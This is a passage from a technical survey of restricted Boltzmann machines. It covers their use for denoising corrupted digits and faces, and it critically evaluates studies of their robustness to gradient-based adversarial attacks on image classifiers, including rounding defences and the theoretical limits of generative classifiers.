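| Standard, trained on noisy digits | 1.68% | 1.95% | 8.72% | 8.01% |
| Sparse, trained on noisy digits | 1.61% | 1.77% | 8.39% | 6.64% |

Sparse connections nearly solve the border problem but help little with random pixels. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of the possible 7-by-7 patches contain no pixel from a two-pixel-wide border, so most hidden units respond exactly as they would to the clean digit. If instead one pixel in ten turns white at random, the chance that a 49-pixel patch contains no altered pixel is $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.6%, so nearly every hidden unit receives some corrupted input.

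### Replacing damaged hidden units

The denoising procedure works on the first hidden layer, not on the pixels. Tang and Eliasmith trained an extra RBM on the hidden activations that clean digits produce, so that this RBM gives unusual patterns of activation a high free energy. For a damaged digit, the procedure then repeats these steps ten times:

1. For each hidden unit, compute how far the free energy would fall if the unit took the value that all the other hidden units predict for it. If the fall exceeds a threshold, release the unit.
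2. Run 50 rounds of Gibbs sampling in the extra RBM, changing only the released units.
3. Generate an image from the cleaned hidden layer and compare it with the input. Multiply each input pixel $v_i$ by $1 - |v_i - r_i|$, where $r_i$ is the generated value, so that pixels that disagree count for less.
4. Recompute the hidden layer from this dimmed input and average it with the cleaned one. Units whose patches agree well with the generated image rely more on the input.

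The threshold falls from 2.0 to 0.2 over the ten rounds, so the procedure begins with the units that look most out of place. Its best feature may be that it needs no description of the noise. It cut the error on random pixels from 65.5% to 3.8% with a network trained only on clean digits, while networks trained on the noise itself did worse on that test.

It helped much less with blocks, reducing the error from 21.8% to 19.1%, while training on noisy digits reduced the error to 8.4%. The first step is probably the cause. It tests whether each unit fits the others, but a block damages a whole group of overlapping patches together, so the damaged units may well fit one another. A bright block also resembles ink. When Tang and Eliasmith supplied the block's position, the error fell from 19% to 10%, which suggests that about half of the mistakes came from failing to find the damage.

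Denoising also carries a small risk for undamaged digits. The extra RBM learned from all ten digits, so lowering an image's free energy can turn an ambiguous 4 into a clear 9. On clean digits, the sparse network made 5 more errors per 10,000 with denoising than without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The Robust Boltzmann Machine

A model that has learned the shapes that damage usually takes should find a damaged block more easily than one that checks units one at a time. Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton built such a model for grey-scale faces in *Robust Boltzmann Machines for Recognition and Denoising* (2012). It combines an RBM for clean faces, a second RBM for the shape of the corruption, and a gate at every pixel that either connects the observed image to the clean one or disconnects them.

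Each pixel $i$ has three variables. The observed value is $\tilde v_i$, the value in the unknown clean image is $v_i$, and the gate $s_i$ is 1 if the pixel is sound and 0 if it is corrupted. The clean-face model has hidden units $h_j$, and the corruption model has hidden units $g_k$. The clean pixels take real values, so the clean-face model is a Gaussian RBM, in which the hidden units set the mean of each pixel:

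$$\mu_i = a_i + \tau_i^2 \sum_j w_{ij} h_j,$$

with $\tau_i$ for the standard deviation around that mean. The energy of the whole machine is

$$
\begin{aligned}
E ={}& \tfrac12\sum_i \frac{\gamma_i^2}{\tau_i^2}\, s_i\,(v_i-\tilde v_i)^2 \\
&- \sum_i d_i s_i - \sum_k e_k g_k - \sum_{i,k} u_{ik}\, s_i g_k \\
&+ \tfrac12\sum_i \frac{(v_i-a_i)^2}{\tau_i^2} - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} v_i h_j \\
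&+ \tfrac12\sum_i \frac{(\tilde v_i-\tilde a_i)^2}{\tilde\tau_i^2}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line uses $s_i$ as a gate. When $s_i = 1$, it penalises any difference between the clean and observed pixel, with a strength set by $\gamma_i$. The penalty vanishes when $s_i = 0$, so the two values can differ by any amount. The terms below it are, in order, the energy of the corruption model (an ordinary RBM with the gates as its visible units), the energy of the clean-face model, and a broad Gaussian that models the corrupted pixels.

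Inference means finding the clean face and the gates that go with an observed image. Gibbs sampling does this in alternation. Given the hidden units, the machine samples each gate, and then each clean pixel given its gate. Given the clean pixels and gates, it samples both sets of hidden units. The formula that Tang and colleagues give for the gate simplifies to

$$p(s_i = 1) = \sigma\!\left(d_i + \sum_k u_{ik} g_k - \tfrac12\ln(1+\gamma_i^2) - \frac{\gamma_i^2}{1+\gamma_i^2}\cdot\frac{(\tilde v_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\tau_i^2}\right).$$

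The mean of the clean pixel is then

$$\frac{s_i\gamma_i^2\,\tilde v_i + \mu_i}{s_i\gamma_i^2 + 1}.$$

Before training, $d_i = 4$, $\gamma_i = 20$ and every $u_{ik}$ is 0. The gate is then open with probability 0.73 for an observed pixel that exactly matches the expected value $\mu_i$. This probability falls to one half at a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations and to 0.03 at 3 standard deviations. When the gate is open, the observation has 400/401 of the weight in the clean pixel's mean, so the clean pixel is almost a copy of the observation. When the gate is shut, the clean pixel is determined by the hidden units and doesn't depend on the observation.

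The gate limits the harm any one pixel can do. In a plain Gaussian RBM, a pixel 10 standard deviations from its expected value adds 50 to the energy, and the hidden units change to reduce that energy. With the gate, the added energy levels off at about 1.3, apart from a small penalty in the noise term. Robust statistics uses the same device, a distribution with heavy tails, to keep a few outliers from dominating an estimate.

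The corruption model affects each gate through the sum over $g_k$. Suppose the pixels around the eyes look wrong and a hidden unit that represents sunglasses switches on, adding -3 to the input of each gate in that region. For a pixel there that happens to have the right brightness, this lowers the probability of an open gate from 0.73 to 0.12. The machine discards the pixel because of its neighbours, which the sparse network could not do because it tested each unit separately.

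The clean-face RBM first trains on clean faces. The full machine then trains on corrupted faces using persistent contrastive divergence, without labels or a clean version of each face. On a face with sunglasses, the inferred gates are speckled at first and settle into the outline of the glasses over 50 passes through the data.

### Results on faces

To test whether learning the shape of the damage helps, Tang and colleagues compared a trained machine with one whose gate biases they had set by hand. They used 32-by-32 images from the Yale Face Database and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, on which a 10-decibel increase means a tenfold lower mean squared error. For scattered noise, which has no shape to learn, the two machines scored about the same, 30.4 and 30.0 decibels, as expected. For a 12-by-12 block, the trained machine scored 28.6 and the hand-tuned one 26.7, a difference of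 about 35% in squared error. Tang and colleagues call this a dramatic improvement. But each score has a standard error above 0.8, so if the trials were independent, the gap is about 1.6 times its own standard error, and this test alone is modest evidence.

A larger experiment used 60,000 faces from the Toronto Face Database for training and 2,000 for testing. The Robust Boltzmann Machine gave the best signal-to-noise ratio on both scattered noise and blocks, ahead of a plain Gaussian RBM, principal component analysis, a Wiener filter (which smooths each pixel using its surroundings) and the nearest training face.

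For recognition, a linear classifier read the hidden units after 30 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The hardest test used the AR Face Database, with 912 undisguised training images of 114 people. Each person also appeared twice in sunglasses and twice in a scarf, and those were the test images. The share of faces identified correctly was:

| Method | Sunglasses | Scarf |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Boltzmann Machine | 84.5% | 80.7% |
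| Plain Gaussian RBM | 61.7% | 32.9% |
| Eigenfaces (principal components) | 66.9% | 38.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 56.1% | 27.0% |
| Raw pixels | 51.3% | 17.5% |

The margin is large, but the comparison is uneven. Tang and colleagues trained one machine on sunglasses images and another on scarf images, apparently the unlabelled test images themselves, while the other methods learned only from undisguised faces. The results therefore show how well the machine handles a kind of covering it was trained on, and are weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The table also omits a classifier trained on artificially covered faces, although training on noisy examples worked best against blocks in the digit experiments. Tang and colleagues argue, fairly, that shadows, reflections and unknown objects are hard to imitate artificially, but a dark band across the eyes would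 not have been hard to add.

### Inputs that the gates cannot repair

A gate responds to a pixel that is far from its expected value, so a small change spread over the whole image has little effect on the gates. Suppose that $\tau_i$ is 0.2 and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, half a standard deviation. For a pixel that matched its expected value, the probability of an open gate falls only from 0.73 to 0.71 at the starting values of the parameters. On average, about 70% of the shift then passes into the estimate of the clean face. The shifts can also add up inside the hidden units, as in the toy machine of the previous section. The changed hidden units move the expected values too, possibly in the attacker's direction.

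Stricter gates would not remove the problem. Natural variation is large enough that a gate that shuts at half a standard deviation would also shut for many uncorrupted pixels, and the machine would have to fill in much of the face without using the observed pixels. Tang and colleagues do not attack their machine or prove a limit on how far a bounded change can move its output. An evaluation would need expectation over transformation, because the machine samples its gates and hidden units.

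The 7-by-7 patch structure helps somewhat, because it cuts the advantage of aligned changes over random ones from as much as 28 times to at most 7 times. It doesn't guarantee robustness, though, because an attacker can change every patch at once.

Repair also depends on the kind of image the machine was trained on. Kobayashi and Watanabe (2025), in *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines*, trained an ordinary RBM on Bach's keyboard music, drawn as piano rolls (black-and-white images with time running across and pitch running up). The machine took 13,824 pixels as input and had 2,048 hidden units. After one Gibbs step, it returned recognisable piano rolls for Bach and for a Mozart piece that was not in its training data. Given the handwritten digits 0, 5 and 8, stretched to the same size as the piano rolls, it returned noise.

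The Bach and Mozart images had free energies of -3,786 and -3,591, far below those of the digits, which lay between -369 and +39. An image of random pixels scored +86. The machine therefore assigns the Mozart image about $e^{3222}$ times the probability of the most probable digit.

The energies may also explain why the output is noise. For the random image, the joint energy was the same in all ten samples of the hidden layer and equal to the free energy, as happens when every hidden unit is firmly off. In that case the energy comes from the pixel biases alone, which must average about -0.012 over the pixels that are on. A pixel with that bias and no input from the hidden layer turns on with probability 0.497, so each output pixel is about equally likely to be on or off. The digit 0 has a similarly small energy and probably ends up in nearly the same state. Bright images seem to switch off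 the hidden units that normally keep most of a piano roll black.

A monitor could have used these free energies to reject the digits, but no reconstruction could have repaired them. It is unclear how far this would generalise, because the digits had between 1,436 and 2,581 active pixels and the music only 360 and 564. Kobayashi and Watanabe caution that the energies may reflect sparseness or horizontal lines rather than musical structure. If the hidden biases also stayed near zero in training, a blank image would have a free energy of about -1,420, lower than that of any of the digits.

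### Missing pixels and later denoising methods

The problem is easier when the positions of the bad pixels are known. In *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025), the RBM reconstructs a half-covered picture of clothing, the reconstruction replaces only the covered half, and the process repeats. *Photonic restricted Boltzmann machine for content generation tasks* (2025) uses optical hardware to restore three partly masked pictures of boots.

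Training is harder if the training images have missing pixels as well. Sekimoto and Yasuda (2025), in *Effective Method for Inverse Ising Problem under Missing Observations*, point out that the data term of the RBM's gradient, which is normally easy to compute, then requires a sum over the missing values and becomes intractable like the model term. They approximate it by sampling from better starting points, and reduce the sampling error by summing exactly over some of the units.

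Cannella, Ding and colleagues (2019) present an approximation that needs less computation in *Perception-Distortion Trade-off with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. Summing out a missing binary pixel adds the term $-\log(1 + e^{a_i + \sum_j w_{ij}h_j})$ to the energy, so the hidden units are no longer independent. They replace this term with a linear approximation, which in effect gives each missing pixel the value $\sigma(a_i)$ that it would have without any input from the hidden layer. Throughout their tests on MNIST, this method had lower reconstruction error than an older one that leaves missing pixels out.

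They also compared RBMs with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. With 90% of the pixels missing at random, the GAN's digits were by far the most realistic by a standard statistical measure, but a simple classifier correctly identified only 35% of them. It correctly identified 60% of the RBM's blurrier reconstructions and 74% of the images filled in by plain diffusion from neighbouring pixels, which needs no training. The GAN had evidently drawn convincing digits that were often the wrong ones, so realism is a poor test of a repair when the goal is to classify the damaged input.

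The RBM did better when rectangles covered 60% of the image. A classifier using its hidden units reached 85.4%, against 79.3% for diffusion and 74.6% for the GAN. Part of that advantage probably comes from the 4,096 hidden features rather than the repair, since the same classifier reached only 78.7% on the RBM's reconstructed pixels.

RBMs were competitive for a time at removing noise whose location was unknown. *Boltzmann Machines and Denoising Autoencoders for Image Denoising* (Cho, 2013) compared Boltzmann machines with denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to map a corrupted image back to the clean one. Neither kind of model had information about the type or level of noise in the test photographs. The Boltzmann machines did as well as the autoencoders, and sometimes better under heavy noise. More hidden layers helped only when the noise was strong. Every image also went through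 a Wiener filter first, so the scores reflect the combined effect of the filter and the model.

Kerger and Miyazaki (2023), in *Quantum Image Denoising*, return to the energy function itself. They look for the image with the lowest energy under a trained RBM after adding a penalty $\rho$ for every pixel that differs from the noisy input. If noise has flipped each pixel with probability $q$ and the RBM has learned the data perfectly, the best penalty is

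$$\rho = \ln\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which is 2.2 for 10% noise. In practice a higher penalty worked better. They recommend computing it as if the noise were a quarter weaker than it is, because a real RBM is only an approximation and should change a pixel only on stronger evidence. On 12-by-12 digits, with a quantum annealer doing the search, this restored more pixels than Gibbs sampling from the same RBM and than three standard filters. On images of bars and stripes, Gibbs sampling was better once the noise reached 20%. The penalty is the same at every pixel, so unlike the Robust Boltzmann Machine this method has no notion of a covered region.

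Mainstream image restoration now uses deep networks that learn to map damaged images directly to clean ones, and diffusion models, which remove noise in many small steps. Cannella and colleagues list several inpainting networks that fill large holes in photographs well if complete images are available for training. Research teams still compete on denoising, and *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026* (Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round. Among energy-based models, Langevin sampling with a deep network has largely replaced the Gibbs sampling used in these machines.

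## Boltzmann machines under gradient attack on handwritten digits

Two studies have attacked Boltzmann machines on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with seemingly contradictory results. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a deep Boltzmann machine misclassified 97.5% of attacked digits. Kehoe and colleagues found that a small RBM classified 81% of attacked digits correctly, and they proposed RBMs as a defence. Kehoe and colleagues leave out details that would show how strong their attacks were, so the conflict may well come from the tests rather than the machines.

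### The attack on a deep Boltzmann machine

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to know whether generative training protects a model. A network that learns only to tell digits apart is not trained to treat a strange input differently from a real digit, while a model of the digits themselves might be confident only on real ones. This was hard to test in 2014 because most generative models either had an inference procedure without a usable derivative or needed a separate classifier on top to reach good accuracy. An attack on a model with a separate classifier might exploit only the classifier.

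The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM) avoids both problems. During training, it predicts random subsets of the pixels and the label from the rest. To classify a digit, it holds the pixels fixed and repeatedly updates the probabilities of the hidden units and the label. Each update is a smooth function of the previous values, so an attacker can differentiate the label probabilities with respect to the pixels.

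The MP-DBM misclassified 0.88% of clean digits. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate to 97.5%, higher than the 89.4% of the ordinary deep classifier in the same paper. The resulting accuracy of 2.5% is well below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the attack was clearly able to use the gradients to reach wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that being generative is not enough to make a model robust, though they allow that another form of generative training might help.

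The result may not carry over to every RBM, because training an MP-DBM involves backpropagation through the inference steps and contrastive divergence does not. Kehoe and colleagues emphasize this difference. They accept that generative models with backpropagation can be vulnerable, but write that generative probabilistic models "are yet to be benchmarked". However, the MP-DBM is a generative probabilistic model with an energy function like that of any other deep Boltzmann machine, so only training without backpropagation remained untested.

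### The RBM as a defence

Kehoe and colleagues trained one RBM with 40 hidden units on images and labels together. With 784 pixels and ten label units, such a machine has about 32,600 weights and biases. They used persistent contrastive divergence with 50 rounds of sampling per update, batches of ten examples and no regularisation. The machine classified each digit by selecting the label with the lowest free energy.

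For comparison, they fine-tuned ResNet18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, with three defences. Adversarial training added attacked images to the training set. Feature squeezing reduced the number of grey levels, and spatial smoothing replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They used untargeted FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks.

A second version of the RBM was trained partly on a D-Wave 2000Q, a quantum annealer with about 2,000 qubits. The user sets a bias for each qubit and a coupling for each connected pair, which together define the energy of each state. Each run tends to end in a low-energy state. If these end states follow a Boltzmann distribution, they can replace the Gibbs samples used in training to estimate averages under the model's distribution.

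The chip could not hold a full-size RBM. Each qubit connects to at most six others, but each pixel of the RBM connects to all 40 hidden units, so a chain of strongly coupled qubits has to represent each unit. In the layout Kehoe and colleagues illustrate, a unit needs one qubit for every four units in the opposite layer, so the RBM for 28-by-28 digits would need about 16,000 qubits. The team therefore shrank the digits to 7 by 7 binary pixels, which reduces the requirement to about 1,200.

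Kehoe and colleagues started with weights from an ordinary RBM trained for 100 passes through the data. They then drew samples from the annealer, 500 per request, each from a 20-microsecond run. They rescaled the coefficients by hand to control the effective temperature, and randomly reversed the signs of some qubits to reduce the effect of control errors. They write that the samples directly follow the desired Boltzmann distribution, but the need for these corrections suggests the match is only approximate.

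The accuracy on attacked digits was:

| Digits and attack | Adversarial training | Feature squeezing | Spatial smoothing | RBM | RBM with D-Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, FGSM | 13.39% | 20.24% | 18.54% | 81.18% | |
| 28 × 28, DeepFool | 12.80% | 19.10% | 19.70% | 83.36% | |
| 28 × 28, Carlini-Wagner | 72.00% | 78.54% | 45.80% | 83.16% | |
| 7 × 7, FGSM | 19.36% | 28.03% | 14.74% | 87.15% | 84.49% |
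| 7 × 7, DeepFool | 21.03% | 26.64% | 13.66% | 84.50% | 85.18% |
| 7 × 7, Carlini-Wagner | 48.24% | 77.15% | 22.00% | 85.71% | 82.92% |

These scores provide no evidence of a quantum advantage. The D-Wave version was 0.7 percentage points better under DeepFool and 2.7 and 2.8 points worse under the other two attacks. With 10,000 test digits, each score has a standard error of about 0.36 points from the choice of digits alone, so the DeepFool gain could easily be due to chance. Kehoe and colleagues call the two versions comparable, which is fair, but they also describe that gain as remarkable.

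### What the scores leave open

Kehoe and colleagues published the study in *Machine Learning: Science and Technology* in 2021. The preprint gives neither the perturbation budget nor the RBM's accuracy on clean digits, so the score of 81% is hard to interpret.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) shows how much accuracy depends on the attack budget. In one test, a white-box attack took repeated gradient-sign steps with momentum, and the accuracy of a generative classifier with a 16-unit bottleneck fell from 83.8% at $\epsilon = 0.10$ to 36.4% at 0.20 and 8.9% at 0.30. Despite its 81%, the RBM could therefore fail badly at the budget of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used.

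The clean accuracy matters because the RBM scored almost the same on full-size digits under all three attacks. Attacks this different would be unlikely to reduce accuracy to nearly the same level if they all worked. The simplest explanation is that none of them had much effect and that the clean accuracy was not far above 83%.

A clean accuracy in the eighties would not be surprising for such a small machine. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that joint training also gives the label little weight. Guessing uniformly among ten labels lowers a model's log-likelihood by only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, whereas the pixels of an image account for far more. Their generative model reached 96.9% on clean MNIST digits with likelihood training alone and 99.0% with an added classification loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour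 photographs in ten classes, adding that loss raised accuracy from 56.8% to 83.2%.

Kehoe and colleagues also leave unclear which model's gradients produced the attacked images. They describe the setting as white-box and say that applying the attacks to a classical RBM is straightforward, but they never state that they computed the gradients from the RBM. If they did, an accuracy of 83% under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner means that something limited the search for adversarial images or made it fail. If they used the ResNet18's gradients, the experiment measured only how well attacks transfer from one kind of model to a very different one.

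Transferred attacks, which use images made to fool other models, can overstate a model's robustness. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a generative classifier that kept 73% accuracy against transferred attacks at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but only 8% against the full set of attacks. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, fell from 78% to 22% in the same comparison.

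The attack software doesn't settle the matter either. Kehoe and colleagues used Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks, without naming a version. Foolbox's documentation page *Gradient-based attacks* describes an attack that follows the gradient with larger and larger steps until the model misclassifies the image. If the library's FGSM worked this way in their experiment, they had no fixed $\epsilon$ to report. The attack could have made large changes to pixels if necessary, and it should have succeeded on most digits. A score of 81% would then suggest that the gradients were useless or came from another model.

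The ResNet18's scores raise further doubts about the Carlini-Wagner attack. With feature squeezing, the network kept 79% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner but only 20% under FGSM, although Carlini-Wagner is usually far stronger. One possible cause is that Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that works, so its images lie just across the decision boundary, and rounding the pixel values when saving the images could undo many of them. Since an ordinary network kept 79% accuracy under this attack, the RBM's 83% is only weak evidence of robustness.

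The authors considered white-box access to the D-Wave version impractical because characterising the distribution of its samples would take too many calls to the annealer. Its three scores are therefore probably for images made to attack another model. White-box access may be easier than they suggest, though, because choosing the label with the lowest free energy requires a set of weights, and anyone who has those weights can differentiate the free energy exactly without using the annealer. Access would be difficult only if the annealer itself produced the labels.

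### Weak baselines

The gap of about 60 points under FGSM and DeepFool also depends on defences that performed unusually badly. The adversarially trained ResNet18 learned from the clean digits and a fixed set of attacked copies. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on constantly renewed adversarial examples, and it kept 82.1% accuracy under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.25$, slightly more than the RBM's 81.18% and at a budget that may have been larger. A later network by Madry and colleagues, trained against many-step attacks, kept 88% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 under all the L-infinity attacks that Schott and colleagues tried.

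Feature squeezing and spatial smoothing had a different handicap. These filters should process an image after the attack, so that they can remove some of the perturbation. By their description, Kehoe and colleagues filtered the test set first and then attacked the filtered images. The filters therefore could not remove any of the perturbation, which makes these two baselines close to undefended networks.

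### How rounding removes small changes

MNIST can also make a weak model look robust because nearly all of its pixels are close to black or white. A classifier can round every pixel to 0 or 1 and lose almost no information. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0.

Rounding pixels to black or white can completely remove a perturbation's effect on a hidden unit. Suppose an image is all black and 392 of its pixels each have a weight of 0.05 to some hidden unit. Raising those pixels by 0.1 increases the unit's input by 1.96, but rounding at 0.5 reduces that increase to zero. Treating each grey value as a probability and sampling the pixel would not help in the same way, because the input would still increase by 1.96 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3.

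Schott and colleagues measured the effect by adding rounding to an ordinary convolutional network and to their generative classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). ABS has a separate generative model for each digit. For a given image, it searches each model for a generated image that comes close, starting from the best of 8,000 random candidates, and chooses the digit that explains the image best. The accuracies under all attacks of each type were:

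| Classifier | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | 12 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Under the L-infinity budget, rounding improved accuracy far more than generative modelling did. It raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%, while ABS without rounding reached only 8%. Against FGSM alone, the ordinary network with rounding kept at least 71%, not far from the RBM's score in the other study.

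Rounding gave no such protection under the L2 budget. Moving a black pixel to the threshold of 0.5 uses 0.25 of the squared budget of 2.25, so the attacker can flip nine black or white pixels. Pixels at the edge of a stroke are already grey, so flipping them uses less of the budget. The rounded network kept only 3% accuracy, and when Schott and colleagues added rounding to ABS, it lost about half of its robustness.

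Rounding pixels to binary values may have affected the RBM's scores. Kehoe and colleagues used Pozas Kerstjens's *ebm torch* package for their RBMs, and it supports both binary and continuous pixels. The 7-by-7 digits were binary before the attack, but Kehoe and colleagues do not state whether the attacked copies were too. If they rounded the attacked copies for the RBM but not for the ResNet18, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of rounding. The ResNet18 scored low on these digits, which shows that its inputs, at least, kept most of the perturbation.

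### Overfitting as an explanation

Kehoe and colleagues attribute the RBM's scores to its generative training. An RBM has to model the whole distribution of images and labels, which is harder than predicting labels and may lower its accuracy on clean digits. They argue that modeling the whole distribution reduces overfitting, while networks that learn only to predict labels overfit and so become vulnerable to attack.

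Overfitting seems unlikely to be the main cause. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had only one weight per pixel and did well on clean test digits, yet it failed on nearly every attacked one. Standard remedies for overfitting also do not solve the problem. Their ordinary deep classifier already used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and averaging twelve networks still left an error rate of 91.1% under attack.

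The comparison between the RBM and the ResNet18 cannot isolate the effect of generative training, because the ResNet18 has over 300 times as many parameters, many more layers and a different training rule. The width of the narrowest layer alone can greatly affect robustness. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* includes a non-generative classifier with bottlenecks of different widths. At $\epsilon = 0.10$, this classifier kept 42.3% accuracy with a 128-unit bottleneck and 72.2% with a 16-unit one. The generative classifier with a 16-unit bottleneck kept 83.8% at the same budget, but at $\epsilon = 0.30$ it kept 8.9%, compared with 20.7% for the non-generative classifier.

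A fairer test would train the same RBM architecture twice. Larochelle and colleagues showed that the formula for the label's probability can be used directly as a training objective, so one copy could be trained on the joint distribution and the other only to predict labels. Both copies would have the same number of units and allow gradients to be computed exactly, so any difference in robustness would come from training. The test should report clean accuracy, use many-step attacks on each copy's own free-energy margin, and increase $\epsilon$ until accuracy falls to zero. If accuracy stayed above zero when $\epsilon$ was large enough to turn every pixel mid-grey, that would indicate a faulty attack.

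After Kehoe's study, Zanola (2021) proposed a network for MNIST in the master's thesis *Biological networks as defense against adversarial attacks*. The network combines a Boltzmann machine with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together.

### Why a good model of the data can still fail

The broader argument for generative classifiers is that an attacker must produce an image that receives the wrong label and also looks likely under the model, since a detector could reject an unlikely one. ABS suggests that this defence can work in some cases, but more because of distance than because of generative modelling in general.

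Leaving aside a term for how typical the generated image is, ABS chooses the digit whose closest generated image has the smallest L2 distance from the input. Let this distance be $d_y$ for the correct digit and $d_c$ for a rival. A change with L2 norm $\epsilon$ can increase $d_y$ by at most $\epsilon$ and reduce $d_c$ by at most $\epsilon$, so the rival cannot win while

$$\epsilon < \frac{d_c - d_y}{2}.$$

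With the omitted term included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed L2 distance of 0.69, which holds only if the search finds the closest image. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, this is a change of about 0.025 per pixel, which is consistent with the poor result under the L-infinity budget. The guarantee does not apply to an RBM, because an RBM's free energy depends on weighted sums of the pixels rather than distances to generated images.

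Fetaya and colleagues proved that no such guarantee can exist for generative classifiers in general, even if the model is almost perfect. Their counterexample has two classes in a high-dimensional space. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and nearly all of class 1 lies much further out. A small share of each class lies inside the ball, but the share of class 0 is much larger, so a point there almost certainly belongs to class 0. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly, but it spreads the probability of class 0 evenly over the combined volume of the ball and the shell.

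This small error can reverse the model's classification inside the ball. In an example with 784 dimensions and a shell of thickness 0.1, the ball holds one in a thousand of the class 0 points and one in a million of the class 1 points. The ball makes up only $1.1^{-784}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-33}$, of the combined volume, so the model assigns almost no probability to class 0 points there. It therefore rates class 1 about $10^{26}$ times as likely as class 0 inside the ball, when the true odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of class 0. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model is still only about 0.03, because so few points lie inside the ball.

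An attacker can move almost any point of class 0 inwards by at most 0.1 and make the model mislabel it with great confidence. The model also assigns the point a much higher likelihood than before, so a detector that rejects unlikely inputs would accept it. The construction depends on the geometry of the data rather than on the type of model, so it applies to energy-based models too. It is a worst case, though, and does not show that real images have this geometry.

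### Generative classifiers on photographs

Fetaya and colleagues used flow models, which transform an image through a series of invertible steps and so give its exact likelihood. Their classifiers reached up to 99.3% accuracy on clean MNIST and 84.0% on CIFAR-10. A detector rejected any image whose likelihood fell below a threshold.

On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the label of every digit within an L2 budget of 1.5, but the detector caught nearly all the attacked images. This makes the RBM's 83% under the same attack look even more doubtful, because it had no detector and had to label every image. When Fetaya and colleagues modified the attack to target the detector too, 14% to 17% of the images fooled both the classifier and the detector, depending on the model.

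They also used the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from an image with a wrong label and moves gradually towards the original digit while keeping the label wrong. The standard version fooled the classifier and escaped the detector on 36% to 43% of digits. A version designed to target the detector never succeeded, probably because its search failed, since it used more information about the defence. The standard version therefore gives the better estimate. On that estimate, the models were robust on at most 57% to 64% of MNIST digits, so the abstract's claim that the models are robust for MNIST seems too generous.

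Results on CIFAR-10 were far worse. The boundary attack aimed at the detector fooled both classifier and detector on every image, with changes of at most 0.13 in L2 norm. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's colour values, would shift each value by less than one of its 256 levels.

Fetaya and colleagues explain the difference by blending pairs of real images from different classes. On MNIST, the model assigned a blend of two digits a much lower likelihood than either digit, so the boundary attack had to cross a region that the detector rejected. On CIFAR-10, it assigned the blends a higher likelihood than the real photographs. The detector therefore accepted the blends, and the classifier often labelled them with high confidence.

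Likelihood was also a poor check on the label. With ten possible labels, the correct one has a probability of 99.999% if its log-likelihood exceeds every other label's by only about 14. Image log-likelihoods run into the thousands and vary between images by much more than that, so an image with a wrong label still falls within the normal range. A threshold on an RBM's free energy could have the same weakness, because free energy differs from negative log-likelihood only by a constant.

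Kehoe and colleagues tested only MNIST, partly because larger or colour images would not fit on the annealer. They suggest extending the method by placing convolutional layers in front of an RBM. A white-box attacker could also exploit those layers, since they are differentiable, and a small change to the input image could cause a large change in the features that reach the RBM.

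## Ensembles of restricted Boltzmann machines generated by a GAN

A vote among many RBMs might withstand altered images better than a single RBM does, if the machines make different mistakes, but training hundreds of them takes time. In *Fast Ensemble Learning Using Adversarially-Generated Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, de Rosa, Roder and Papa (2021) propose saving time by using a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce new RBMs rather than new images. They motivate the method by claiming that RBMs are susceptible to "slightly or profoundly modified data". However, they tested only on unaltered images, so their results show how well generated RBMs handle ordinary digits and how long they take to make, but not whether they are robust.

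### Two meanings of "adversarial"

A GAN is adversarial because two networks compete during training, not because an attacker alters the input, as in an adversarial example. The generator turns random noise into samples, the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real, and each improves in response to the other.

In their introduction, De Rosa and colleagues move from one meaning of "adversarial" to the other. They describe adversarial learning as adding noisy data to a network's training, note that too much noise hurts the network while it learns nothing from too little, and present the GAN as a solution. This argument would fit a GAN that made altered digits for the RBMs to train on, but their GAN makes weight matrices, and the RBMs train only on clean digits.

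*Boltzmann Encoded Adversarial Machines* (Fisher, Smith and Walsh, 2018) introduces BEAMs, which are RBMs trained against an adversary, as in a GAN. The adversary is meant to correct a weakness of maximum likelihood, which barely penalises a model for giving high probability to things that never occur. Suppose a model puts 10% of its probability on images that make up one in a million of the data, and otherwise matches the data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence that maximum likelihood minimises, which is an average over the data, is only 0.105. The reverse divergence, which is an average over the model's own samples, is about 1.06.

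A BEAM therefore maximises a mixture

$$\gamma\,\mathcal{L} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{A},$$

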